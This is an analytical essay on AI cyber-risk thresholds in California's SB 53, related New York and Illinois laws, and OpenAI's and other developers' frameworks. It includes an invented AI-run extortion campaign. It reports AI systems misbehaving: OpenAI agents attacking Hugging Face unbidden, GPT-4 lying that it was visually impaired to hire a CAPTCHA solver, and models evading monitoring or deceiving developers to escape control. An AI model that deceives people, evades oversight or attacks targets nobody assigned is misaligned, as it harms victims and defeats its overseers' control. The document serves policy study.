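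The other part covered a model that acted "with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and did something that would be a crime if a human did it. Any offence in California's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence counted, as did soliciting or aiding one, provided the harm was large enough. A cyberattack on an ordinary company would presumably have come under this part, because it wouldn't have been an attack on critical infrastructure. SB 1047 also included any other grave harm of comparable severity.

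This breadth came with much heavier duties. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for repeat offences. Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it covered only the largest models and ignored where people used them. Those reasons don't explain why SB 53 has a much narrower clause on hacking.

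### How the wording narrowed during 2025

SB 53 was initially close to SB 1047 in this respect. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 8 April, describes a bill that simply listed "a cyberattack" in its definition of what was then called "critical risk". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, describes an intermediate version. The amendments of 5 September introduced the final wording.

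| Version | Cyberattacks | Other crimes | Human involvement | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Conducting them, or giving precise instructions, against critical infrastructure | Any that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | "Limited", for other crimes only | Mass casualties or at least $500 million |
| SB 53, March 2025 | Any | Same as SB 1047 | "Limited", for other crimes only | More than 100 people or $1 billion |
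| SB 53, July 2025 | Conducting or assisting | Extortion, theft, serious or violent felonies | "Limited", for other crimes only | More than 100 people or $1 billion, from one "incident, scheme, or course of conduct" |
| SB 53 as enacted | Conducting only | Murder, assault, extortion, theft | "No meaningful", for cyberattacks too | More than 50 people or $1 billion, from one incident |

Until September 2025, these versions applied the autonomy condition only to ordinary crimes, not to cyberattacks. The last round of amendments then extended it to cyberattacks and made it stricter, changing the requirement from limited oversight to no meaningful oversight. If a gang leader checks on his model once a week, the model is under limited oversight, but it is much less clear that it is under no meaningful oversight.

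The same amendments removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct". This change matters most for fraud against many people, which would easily count as a "scheme" but is hard to describe as a "single incident".

Other changes made the threshold easier to meet. The required number of casualties fell from more than 100 to more than 50, and "materially contribute" replaced the March requirement that the developer's work "will result in" the harm.

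It is less clear why legislators confined the clause to unsupervised attacks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the September amendments narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, and it listed more than a dozen changes. The only item that might cover this change is "Narrowing and refining various definitions". In the part of the industry letter that the California Legislature quotes, the groups complained about company size, trade secrets, whistleblower rules and fines, but didn't mention the cyber clause.

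The bill's expansion may be part of the explanation. In March it mainly protected employees who reported dangers and set out a plan for public computing, so a wide definition placed little burden on developers. By September the same definition determined what they had to publish and report.

If a dispute reaches court, this history will probably help developers. A judge could infer from the deletion of "assist" that legislators meant to leave assistance out, and infer something similar about schemes. The other side could cite a provision requiring courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. That might help with a vague word such as "meaningful", but it's a weak basis for restoring words that legislators deleted.

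### What the definition triggers

Most of SB 53's duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. They must publish frameworks that set out their thresholds for catastrophic risk and describe how they apply safeguards and use outside assessors. Each developer sets its own thresholds and may define several tiers.

A large developer must review its framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from using models internally.

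If a large developer fails to comply with its own framework, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic supported the bill partly because it makes developers' commitments enforceable. In a letter that the California Legislature quotes, the company argued that without such a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety programmes.

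Incident reporting also applies to smaller frontier developers. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model or by unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that make it work). It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

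On a natural reading, then, a developer might not have to report a $200 million theft that its model carried out with no human supervision, because the loss is too small to count as catastrophic and nobody was hurt. The July draft would have covered the theft if the developer or user had lost control of the model, but the September amendments removed property damage from the loss-of-control category. Similarly, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face in 2026 would have to be reported only if it involved injuries, catastrophic losses or the kind of deception the law covers.

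The law's whistleblower protections also use the definition. Employees responsible for managing the risk of safety incidents can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk without retaliation. This part of the law uses "foundation model" instead of "frontier model" in the definition, so employees can also report dangers from models too small for the publication rules.

### OpenAI's framework as a compliance document

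OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its compliance document for SB 53 and also serves as a public summary for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. The document sets its threshold for harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident, which is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's threshold. That wording omits the statute's "serious injury", although OpenAI writes elsewhere that the document covers catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them.

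OpenAI kept most of its existing wording for cyber but relabelled it. Tier 1 includes material technical help with attacks that use known methods. Tier 2 corresponds to High and adds "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Tier 3 repeats the two routes to Critical.

OpenAI's cyber category is therefore broader than the SB 53 clause. It covers models that make attacks easier for unskilled people, whether or not a human supervises the attack, and a model can reach Tier 3 by writing exploits that humans then use. This may be partly because the same document also has to satisfy the European code. SB 53 allows developers to go further than its definition requires.

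The translation is weaker for the other crimes. OpenAI places autonomous murder, assault, extortion and theft under "loss of control", a category for risks that arise because people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That category fits a model that steals on its own initiative, but not the model in the contractor example, which is doing what the fraud ring told it to do.

The loss-of-control tiers cover how well a model completes long tasks, how well it understands its situation and whether it can evade monitoring, but they don't include any of these crimes. To reach Tier 2, a model must work at roughly the level of a human expert and reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. A model that could persuade a fund to hand over $1.1 billion but couldn't hide its reasoning from its developer would seem to fall short of Tier 2. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory,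 except those for AI that improves itself.

Extortion that begins with a computer break-in would at least fall under the cyber tiers. For fraud carried out through conversation alone, OpenAI has a category that explicitly mentions fraud but no settled threshold. The framework also has a category for harmful manipulation, which SB 53 doesn't list as a danger, but the tier for it is still exploratory.

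The SB 53 penalty for breaking a framework applies to the document that serves as the developer's framework under the law, which for OpenAI is the *Frontier Governance Framework*. That document has no Tier 3 equivalent of the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt development at Critical. Under it, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and may approve continued development when the risk is acceptable. California therefore probably could not fine OpenAI merely for falling short, in August 2026, of the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt. It might still act if OpenAI made a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever the statement appeared.

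### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since adopted California's definition. Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that she had threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. The compromise replaced much of the bill's text. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

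Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the New York and California laws use the same definition of catastrophic risk and require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The main differences are that New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, as MultiState notes, compared with California's usual 15 days, and gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to make rules.

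SB 53 gives no California agency the authority to define "meaningful" oversight by regulation. If New York's office can and does clarify the term, developers in both states will have a practical reason to follow its interpretation, although it wouldn't bind a California court.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The clause appears word for word in an earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the enacted definition as consistent with those of the other two states.

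Illinois differs most from California and New York in requiring large developers to hire independent auditors. California's legislators had planned to require audits from 2030 but dropped them in September 2025, and the final version of New York's law omits them too. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the Illinois requirement the first of its kind in the country. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control don't mention autonomous fraud, so an auditor would have an obvious reason to ask what the company does about it.

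From January 2027, the oversight condition that California added in September 2025 will apply in three states. In those states, hacking directed by a human will not count as catastrophic, however much a model helps, unless the incident also involves one of the other listed dangers.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The Office of Emergency Services can also let developers follow a designated federal standard for incident reports if that standard is at least as strict. New York's law similarly allows alternative reporting standards, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*.

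Outsiders can't easily see how California's reporting rules are working, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised annual summaries on 1 January 2027. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations for updating SB 53 by the same date. The department must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but is not required to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

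## Should the trigger be full automation, assistance to attackers, or harm?

California's legislators tied part of their definition to a model acting without meaningful oversight, and OpenAI based much of its High threshold on automation. A rule could instead apply once a model makes human attackers much faster, or once its release would probably cause a certain amount of damage.

### Full automation and the shortage of skilled attackers

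The main argument for using full automation as the trigger is that few people know how to break into a well-run network, and their working hours are limited. Some invented numbers show how this limit changes as a model takes over more of the work.

Suppose a criminal group has five skilled operators who each work 160 hours a month, and an intrusion takes 100 hours of skilled work. The group has 800 hours, so it can attack eight targets a month. Now suppose the group can spend $1 million a month on a model that costs $500 per target to run. The last column of the table shows a newcomer with the same budget who knows nothing about hacking and can't hire anyone who does.

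| Skilled human hours per target | Targets a month, group of five | Targets a month, newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no model) | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 80 | 0 |
| 1 | 800 | 0 |
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Removing the first 90 hours of skilled work raises the group's output tenfold. Removing the last hour multiplies it by only 2.5, because the computing budget then becomes the limit. The newcomer, however, can't attack anyone until that last hour is removed, after which he can attack 2,000 targets a month.

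Full automation also changes how quickly attackers can grow. If each target took an hour of human work, the group would have to find five more skilled people it trusts before it could double its output. With full automation, it would only need another $1 million.

The example assumes that the last hour takes skill. If that hour consists of clicking "approve", the newcomer can do it himself, and the labour shortage is over even though a human takes part in every attack. OpenAI's phrase about removing bottlenecks covers this case fairly well, but a rule based only on whether a human was present would miss it. Other limits might remain. Someone has to launder the money, and after a few hundred attacks defenders would probably recognise the model's methods and start blocking them.

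Evaluators can also observe whether an operation was fully automated. They can log every human intervention and check whether the stolen file left the network, so they can agree about what a model did even if they disagree about how dangerous it is.

A third advantage is that the trigger does not cover ordinary assistance. A network administrator asks many of the same questions as an intruder, so a strict rule on assistance could apply to almost any model that is good at programming. Sam Altman has argued that releasing current models quickly is essential for making software more secure before stronger models arrive, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*. He has a commercial interest in that view, but delaying such releases is a real drawback of setting the threshold too low.

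A model that can complete an attack alone might attack a target nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face. A trigger that measures how much a model helps people carry out attacks might not detect this danger.

### The case for assistance

The second row of the table is the best argument against waiting for full automation. At ten human hours per target, the group attacks 72 more targets a month than it did without the model, even though the model still hasn't completed an attack by itself. If each intrusion costs its victim $2 million, this one group of five people causes an extra $144 million in damage a month, or about $1.7 billion a year.

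Speed can matter even more when attackers are racing to use a flaw before defenders fix it. Suppose a software maker releases a fix, most customers install it within two weeks, and a skilled team needs three weeks to work out how to exploit the flaw. The team will be too late to attack most customers. If a model makes the work three times faster, the team has a working exploit after one week and another week to use it, which gives it a good chance of success. A state's hackers may care about one power grid rather than a thousand small companies, and they would benefit from this help even if the model couldn't work alone.

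One case that fits the argument came in May 2026, when Google reported that a criminal group had used a language model to find a previously unknown flaw in a popular system administration tool (WTOP News, *Google disrupts hackers using AI to exploit an unknown weakness*, 2026). The flaw let the group get past two-factor authentication, but Google said it disrupted the planned operation before the group did any damage. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence arm, said AI would be "a huge advantage because they can move a lot faster".

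This is only modest evidence, because Google named neither the model nor the target, and the report doesn't show how long the group would have needed without the model. It is also stronger evidence against a rule that requires a model to carry out a whole operation than against OpenAI's rule, under which a model can reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws.

The difficulty with an assistance trigger is deciding what to measure. If the group that spends 100 hours on each target uses 20 of those hours to write exploits, a model that makes this task ten times faster cuts it to two hours. Each target then takes 82 hours, and the group goes from eight targets a month to just under ten. A developer that reported a "tenfold uplift" would be correct about exploit writing but would greatly overstate the effect on the whole operation.

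The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, advises companies to write detailed attack scenarios and look for the stages where attackers would need a model's help or gain a significant advantage from it. A tenfold gain at a bottleneck deserves much more attention than the same gain at a stage that attackers already find easy.

Someone also has to choose how much assistance is too much. A twofold saving would bring the group to 16 targets a month, and ordinary software may well have given attackers gains that large already. OpenAI's old Medium level implied roughly a twofold saving, and the company could still release models that reached it. Magic's factor of ten is easier to defend as a sign of serious danger, but a threshold that high gives less warning.

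### The case for harm

People want thresholds in order to prevent harm, so harm is a natural trigger. The rule would apply regardless of the method used, so a developer wouldn't need to settle whether a human's daily check counts as intervention, or whether finding a flaw is worse than using it.

A threshold based on harm also stays useful longer than one based on measured ability. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates the length of the cyber tasks models can complete, measured by the time human experts need for them. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Two new models then significantly outperformed that trend. They succeeded almost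 every time on the longest tasks in a limited test suite, which left the institute little room to measure further improvement.

A threshold tied to a score on those tasks would have become obsolete within months. This is stronger evidence against fixed test scores than against descriptions of capability, because a description such as "can break into a well-defended company" is still meaningful after a model has passed every test in the suite. The meaning of such descriptions also changes over time, though, since a well-defended company in 2026 has different defences from one in 2023.

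A harm trigger would replace a test of the model with an unreliable forecast. A simple forecast might multiply four numbers: how many groups would use the model, how many extra attacks each would make, what share would succeed, and what each success would cost. Suppose a developer's best guess comes to $1 billion a year. If all four numbers are off by a factor of three in the same direction, the true figure is either $81 billion or about $12 million. Errors usually cancel out to some extent, but even two that don't would give a range from $111 million to $9 billion. The developer also has an incentive to guess low, because it wants to release the model.

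A threshold based on actual harm wouldn't require a forecast, but it may be met too late, because a company can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

Harm therefore helps in deciding which abilities deserve a threshold, but it is a poor test of whether a particular model has crossed one. A developer could use both assistance to attackers and full automation as triggers. It could impose lighter duties, such as closer monitoring of accounts, when a model gives skilled attackers a large measured gain, and reserve heavier duties for models that remove the need for skill. OpenAI's compliance document for SB 53 already does something like this, since its lowest cyber tier covers material technical help with known kinds of attack.

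### What other developers and the European Union use

Most other large developers have put more weight on assistance than OpenAI has. The table describes the cyber provisions in force around the time of METR's 2025 comparison. Some developers have revised their frameworks since.

| Framework | What the cyber provision describes | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Assistance and harm |
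| Anthropic | No formal threshold; the company was studying models that enhance or automate sophisticated attacks | None |
| Meta | Catastrophic outcomes, including an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network | Harm, with full automation in the scenarios |
| Microsoft | How much a model improves attackers' abilities | Assistance |
| Amazon | Enough help for a moderately skilled attacker to find new, valuable flaws and automate their exploitation | Assistance, with some automation |
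| xAI | Mainly how often a model answers restricted requests | Assistance |
| EU code of practice | Lower barriers to entry for attackers, or attacks with much greater impact | Assistance and harm |

Meta's approach is the closest to OpenAI's operation condition, but Meta started by describing a catastrophe and then asked whether a model would uniquely enable it. A model that gave substantial help towards the catastrophe without uniquely enabling it would not reach Meta's most serious level.

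xAI's measure differs from the rest because a refusal rate depends on a model's training as well as its ability. Two equally capable models would score differently if one refused more often. The measure is useful for judging safeguards, but it reveals little about what a thief could do with a stolen copy after training away the refusals.

Anthropic's 2026 policy also appears to have no separate cyber threshold. The company can still restrict a model because of its hacking abilities, but outsiders can't check that decision against a stated threshold.

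The European Union's code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, lists "cyber offence" as one of four systemic risks that companies signing its safety chapter must assess. It describes the risk as large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. The code mentions that a model could increase this risk by automating the discovery of flaws, but it doesn't limit the risk to models that act alone. It sets no threshold and leaves signatories to define their own measurable tiers, which must refer to capabilities and may also refer to estimates of risk. A company could therefore base a tier on full automation, but it would still have to assess how its model helps human attackers.

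### Google DeepMind's lost autonomy level

Google DeepMind once had separate thresholds for automation and assistance. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, included a cyber autonomy level for a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. An "enablement" level covered a model that let an amateur carry out sophisticated and severe attacks.

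The autonomy level required much less of a model than OpenAI's thresholds do. An opportunistic attacker targets whatever is easy to break into, such as a dentist's office that hasn't updated its server for years. Google DeepMind presumably reasoned that even easy attacks become serious when a machine can repeat them endlessly, which is the labour argument at its simplest.

The second version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in February 2025, had one cyber threshold for autonomy and another for uplift. The third version, in September 2025, kept only the uplift threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the critical threats that need the most rigorous governance. That may be why it dropped the autonomy threshold, since automated attacks on poorly defended organisations seem unlikely to be among the most critical threats. But a model that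 could run thousands of such attacks would no longer reach a cyber threshold if their combined harm fell short of "severe scale".

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains, alongside its existing critical capability levels. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes these as an improvement but criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

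### Criticism of OpenAI's cyber thresholds

Critics of OpenAI's thresholds have mostly argued that they come too late. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold "pretty vague" and too dependent on automation. It adds that setting the cyber threshold too high delays safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour, because no other category clearly triggers them. If a model became good at deceiving its developers before it became good at hacking, the framework would not require these safeguards unless OpenAI forecast that the model would soon reach a higher level.

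*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* raises the same concern about High, and also that a model might go from High to Critical very quickly. OpenAI applied its first Critical label seven months after its first High label, which gives this second concern some support. A developer that waits until it reaches High to prepare for Critical may have only a few months.

One remedy would be a safety buffer, which *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* recommends. Testers would estimate how much better a model might perform with cleverer prompting or better tools, then add that margin to its score. For example, if a model completed 30 percent of test intrusions and testers thought skilled users could get it to 45 percent, the developer would act as though it had scored 45 percent. OpenAI's framework has no such margin, but the company did something similar the first time it treated a model as High,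 which it did purely as a precaution.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered these critics directly. Its closest reply came on 18 August 2026, when it said it needed a "broader approach" that would extend beyond the current framework. By then its new monitoring rule already used a different trigger, a model's general ability compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, so staff don't have to show that a model can automate an attack or help anyone with one.

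### The proposal for general limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed extending that idea to the whole industry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also wanted developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They reasoned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding.

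The measure they favour, perplexity, comes from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. At each point the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To calculate log-perplexity, researchers take the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, average these over a long text and remove the minus sign. Lower figures are better. With natural logarithms, 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 percent, and 0.76 means about 47 percent.

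OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5, which scored about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use step-by-step reasoning productively. Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and concedes OpenAI may not be testing for them.

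That concession is the best argument for a general measure. A threshold defined by a cyberattack protects people only from dangers that somebody has thought of. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticised OpenAI in 2025 for defending only against threats it could describe in detail. A limit on general ability could take effect before anyone identified the next threat.

But perplexity doesn't register improvements from later training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores even though almost three years separated them. OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores jumped in late 2025, within that period, so a perplexity limit would probably have missed the jump. It would also fail to distinguish a general model from a version that a developer had trained further to break into networks.

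Perplexity is also hard for outsiders to check. Pachocki's figures come from OpenAI's internal codebase, which other companies can't use to test their own models. Developers also split text into tokens differently, which changes the scores. And because no text is perfectly predictable, perplexity has a minimum above zero, which nobody knows. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. Regulators would have to set limits closer and closer together without knowing how small the gaps need to be.

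Altman and Brockman propose using perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would cover some of these gaps. For cyber, though, those evaluations would have to include tests of what a model can do to a network, and developers would still have to decide whether automation or assistance matters more. A general limit could supplement thresholds for particular operations but couldn't easily replace them.

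The proposal leaves open where the first limit would be, who would verify compliance, and what would happen to a company that broke the limit, as Diario TI's Spanish-language news report *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. Altman and Brockman said they wanted a common standard because OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September, putting itself at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether its rivals were following comparable rules.

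Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a rival plan a few hours earlier. According to Diario TI, he welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure but wanted the limits set in law. Under his plan, public agencies or licensed outside testers could block a model's training or release. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor.

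## How much human involvement takes an operation outside the wording

OpenAI's cyber thresholds and the SB 53 clause both depend partly on how little a human does, so slightly more human involvement might take an operation outside them. For example, an extortionist could approve each phase of an attack that a model plans and carries out. The model's developer could then argue that the attack wasn't autonomous and that the model falls below the threshold.

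Few published sources appear to state this objection. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* comes closest when it worries about models that help human attackers enormously before they automate anything, but that complaint is about timing. *More on SB 53*, a critical commentary on the law, lists "no meaningful human oversight" among the law's vague standards, but its main concern there is lawsuits by employees.

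The extortionist has no reason to care about either text. SB 53 places duties on developers, and he has committed extortion however many phases he approves, so only the developer benefits if his approvals count as human involvement. If he supervises the model, it's probably because he doesn't trust it or wants to set the ransom himself.

### Ratings based on ability

Human supervision of an operation shouldn't keep a model from meeting a capability threshold. A model that can complete an intrusion alone still meets one for autonomous intrusion when a cautious criminal supervises it.

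A developer might instead build the approvals into its product, so that the model has to wait for a click before it touches a new machine. That would be a safeguard, and OpenAI assesses safeguards separately from ability. Someone who stole the model could run it without the approvals. OpenAI rated Astra Critical even though the model already has a similar safeguard. When a monitor pauses one of Astra's tasks, OpenAI may ask users of ChatGPT or Codex, its coding product, to review the action before the model continues.

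A model that has only been tested with some supervision is harder to rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, the safety report on Sol and two smaller models, describes a test in which Sol spent days looking for flaws in browsers and other well-protected software. Sol's campaigns were "supervised and redirected over time", though the report doesn't specify whether people or software redirected them. Sol found promising bugs, and in some cases learned to read or alter a program's memory in a controlled way, but it "did not independently produce" a complete working exploit. OpenAI treated this as evidence against a Critical rating.

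OpenAI wasn't using the loophole here, because Sol fell short even with the supervision it had. But the reason it fell short supports the objection. According to OpenAI, Sol searched widely enough but lacked judgement about which leads to pursue seriously and how to turn a crash into something an attacker could use. An expert can supply some of that judgement in a few sentences. If she tells the model to drop eleven of its twelve leads and spend the week on the other, she has done very little of the work but may have supplied the one thing the model lacked. A model could therefore deserve a rating below Critical even though it could build Critical-level exploits with occasional help from one expert.

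OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* reports the same bottleneck for a model earlier than Sol. When it announced Sol, OpenAI acknowledged that benchmark thresholds "cannot capture every way a model may be used", and gave this as one reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release. That is a sensible response, but the rating still doesn't cover what an expert and the model could do together.

Human involvement did not keep Astra's rating down. Experts led the assessments in which Astra built its exploits, but OpenAI still credited the exploits to the model. OpenAI did not disclose in its post how much the experts steered the model. If they offered hints, the model might meet only the company's looser description, "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model two days later, repeats that description.

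Approvals matter even less for High, because its wording doesn't exclude human intervention. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI, found that the model significantly helped novices and moderately skilled attackers, and concluded that it "may remove some existing bottlenecks" by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Irregular also found that GPT-5.5 was weak at operational security, which includes avoiding detection. A human would therefore still have had work to do in a real attack, but OpenAI treated the model as High anyway.

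### A criminal's oversight under SB 53

The SB 53 clause describes what a model does in an incident, so the operator's role can decide whether the clause applies. On the plain reading, a criminal's supervision counts as human oversight. The text in Counsel Stack, a legal database, refers to "human" oversight without requiring the human to be honest. The next item in the definition, about models that evade the control of their "developer or user", doesn't distinguish honest users from dishonest ones either. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a summary written after the signing, shortens the clause to "autonomous crime", a phrase people wouldn't normally use for an attack that a gang leader directed throughout.

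The plain reading is strange because two gangs could use the same model to do the same damage, and only the gang that supervised it less would have caused a catastrophe in the legal sense. The police would have somebody to arrest under ordinary criminal law in either case, since the person who gave the unsupervised model its goal is just as guilty of extortion as a person who directs the attack. This weakens the defence that human-directed attacks can be left to criminal law.

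On the contrary reading, oversight is meaningful only if it could prevent the harm. Another part of the statute gives this reading some support. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists a duty for developers to manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Oversight there clearly means a check on dangerous behaviour, which a gang leader's supervision does not provide.

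But a gang leader could prevent the harm by telling the model to stop. To exclude him, this reading would have to require a supervisor who wants to prevent the harm. The clause would then cover almost every deliberate crime that a model carries out, however closely a criminal directs it, and the condition would exclude little except accidents under honest supervision. Legislators tightened the condition in September 2025, so a court would probably hesitate to make it nearly meaningless.

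A more workable reading is that oversight is meaningful if a person roughly understands what the model is doing and has a real opportunity to change it, whatever their motives. An attentive gang leader would meet this test, but someone who clicks "yes" without reading would not. This reading fits the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's explanation that models were a new kind of danger because they could operate "with minimal or no human prompting". The word "minimal" suggests that the committee, at least, did not expect one click to take an attack outside the clause.

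People can take part in an operation without overseeing any of it. The committee recounts a test in which GPT-4 tried to hire a worker to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a bot, the model claimed to be a person with impaired vision. A courier or bank-account holder similarly deceived by a model would be involved in the crime, but shouldn't count as a meaningful supervisor on any of these readings.

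The choice of reading matters less before a model's release, when a developer assessing foreseeable risks has to consider all of the model's likely users. If the model can run an entire extortion campaign alone, the developer can't assume that every criminal will supervise it. One gang's approvals may therefore determine whether the developer has to report that gang's attack, but the developer's framework still covers the model. The plain reading leaves a larger gap for a model that is dangerous only with supervision, because the clause wouldn't cover even a near-certain $5 billion attack.

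How the wording is read also affects employees who want to report a danger. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that whistleblowers must show that a risk meets every part of the definition. *More on SB 53* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that employees need only "reasonable cause" and can easily find it in terms this vague. A vague term probably helps an employee once a case reaches court, but it may discourage a cautious one from speaking up.

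### An extortion campaign in three versions

Consider an invented campaign against a payments company with a well-defended network. It has eight stages:

1. Choose the victim.
2. Map its network and staff.
3. Enter through a previously unknown flaw.
4. Spread to other machines and gain permissions.
5. Copy customer records and destroy the originals.
6. Set a price and send the demand.
7. Negotiate.
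8. Collect the payment and decide what to do with the records.

Assume that the model is a frontier model and that it invents a new hidden channel for controlling the machines it takes over, so its methods count as novel. Assume also that the developer could have foreseen such an attack and that it destroys $1.2 billion of property in a single incident.

In one version, the operator types that he wants $40 million from a large payments company, then waits. In another, he also approves the choice of victim and the ransom demand. In the last, he reads a summary before every stage and agrees to proceed. In the table, the campaign is evidence about the model's rating under OpenAI's thresholds, while the SB 53 clause applies to the incident itself.

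| Version | High | Critical | SB 53 clause, if a criminal's oversight counts | SB 53 clause, if only a supervisor who wants to prevent harm counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | Strong evidence | Strong evidence | Covered | Covered |
| Two approvals | Strong evidence | Fairly strong evidence | Doubtful | Covered |
| Approval of every stage | Fairly strong evidence | Unclear without a further test | Probably not covered | Covered |

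The same model carries out all three versions, so its correct rating is the same in every row, and only the strength of the evidence differs. Testers could resolve the doubt by repeating the attack on a cyber range, replacing the operator with a program that answers "yes" to every request for approval. If the model succeeds as often as before, the operator's only contribution was to approve its requests.

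The version with two approvals is the hardest to classify under the SB 53 clause. The operator approved the model's choice of victim and its ransom demand, arguably the two most important decisions, but nobody supervised the break-in. The clause covers "conduct" that is "either a cyberattack" or one of the listed crimes, so a court could treat the break-in as an unsupervised cyberattack and the later demand as supervised extortion. Since the break-in caused the $1.2 billion of damage, the clause might still apply.

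An operator who sometimes refuses the model's plans contributes more than consent. Suppose an attack has eight stages, the model's plan for each stage is sound 80 percent of the time, and acting on a bad plan ends the attack. If the model works alone, or for someone who approves every plan, it completes all eight stages in 0.8^8, or about 17 percent, of its attempts.

Suppose an expert reads each plan, always recognises a bad one and lets the model try once more. Each stage then succeeds 96 percent of the time, and the whole eight-stage attack succeeds in 0.96^8, or about 72 percent, of attempts. If the expert checks only two stages, the attack succeeds in about 24 percent of attempts.

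The records of the two fully supervised campaigns would look much alike, except that the expert would typically have refused one or two plans. Those refusals more than quadrupled the success rate. A test of autonomy would measure only the 17 percent success rate. That might be enough for High, since a gang that attacked a thousand companies would still break into about 170. But it would greatly understate the danger from a skilled group that cares about a single target.

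### Token approval in data protection law

European data protection law has dealt with a similar loophole for years. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing, such as an automatic refusal of credit. A bank could try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on every automated recommendation.

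The Article 29 Working Party, a body of European data protection authorities, wrote in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) that a company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by inventing human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it doesn't count as human involvement.

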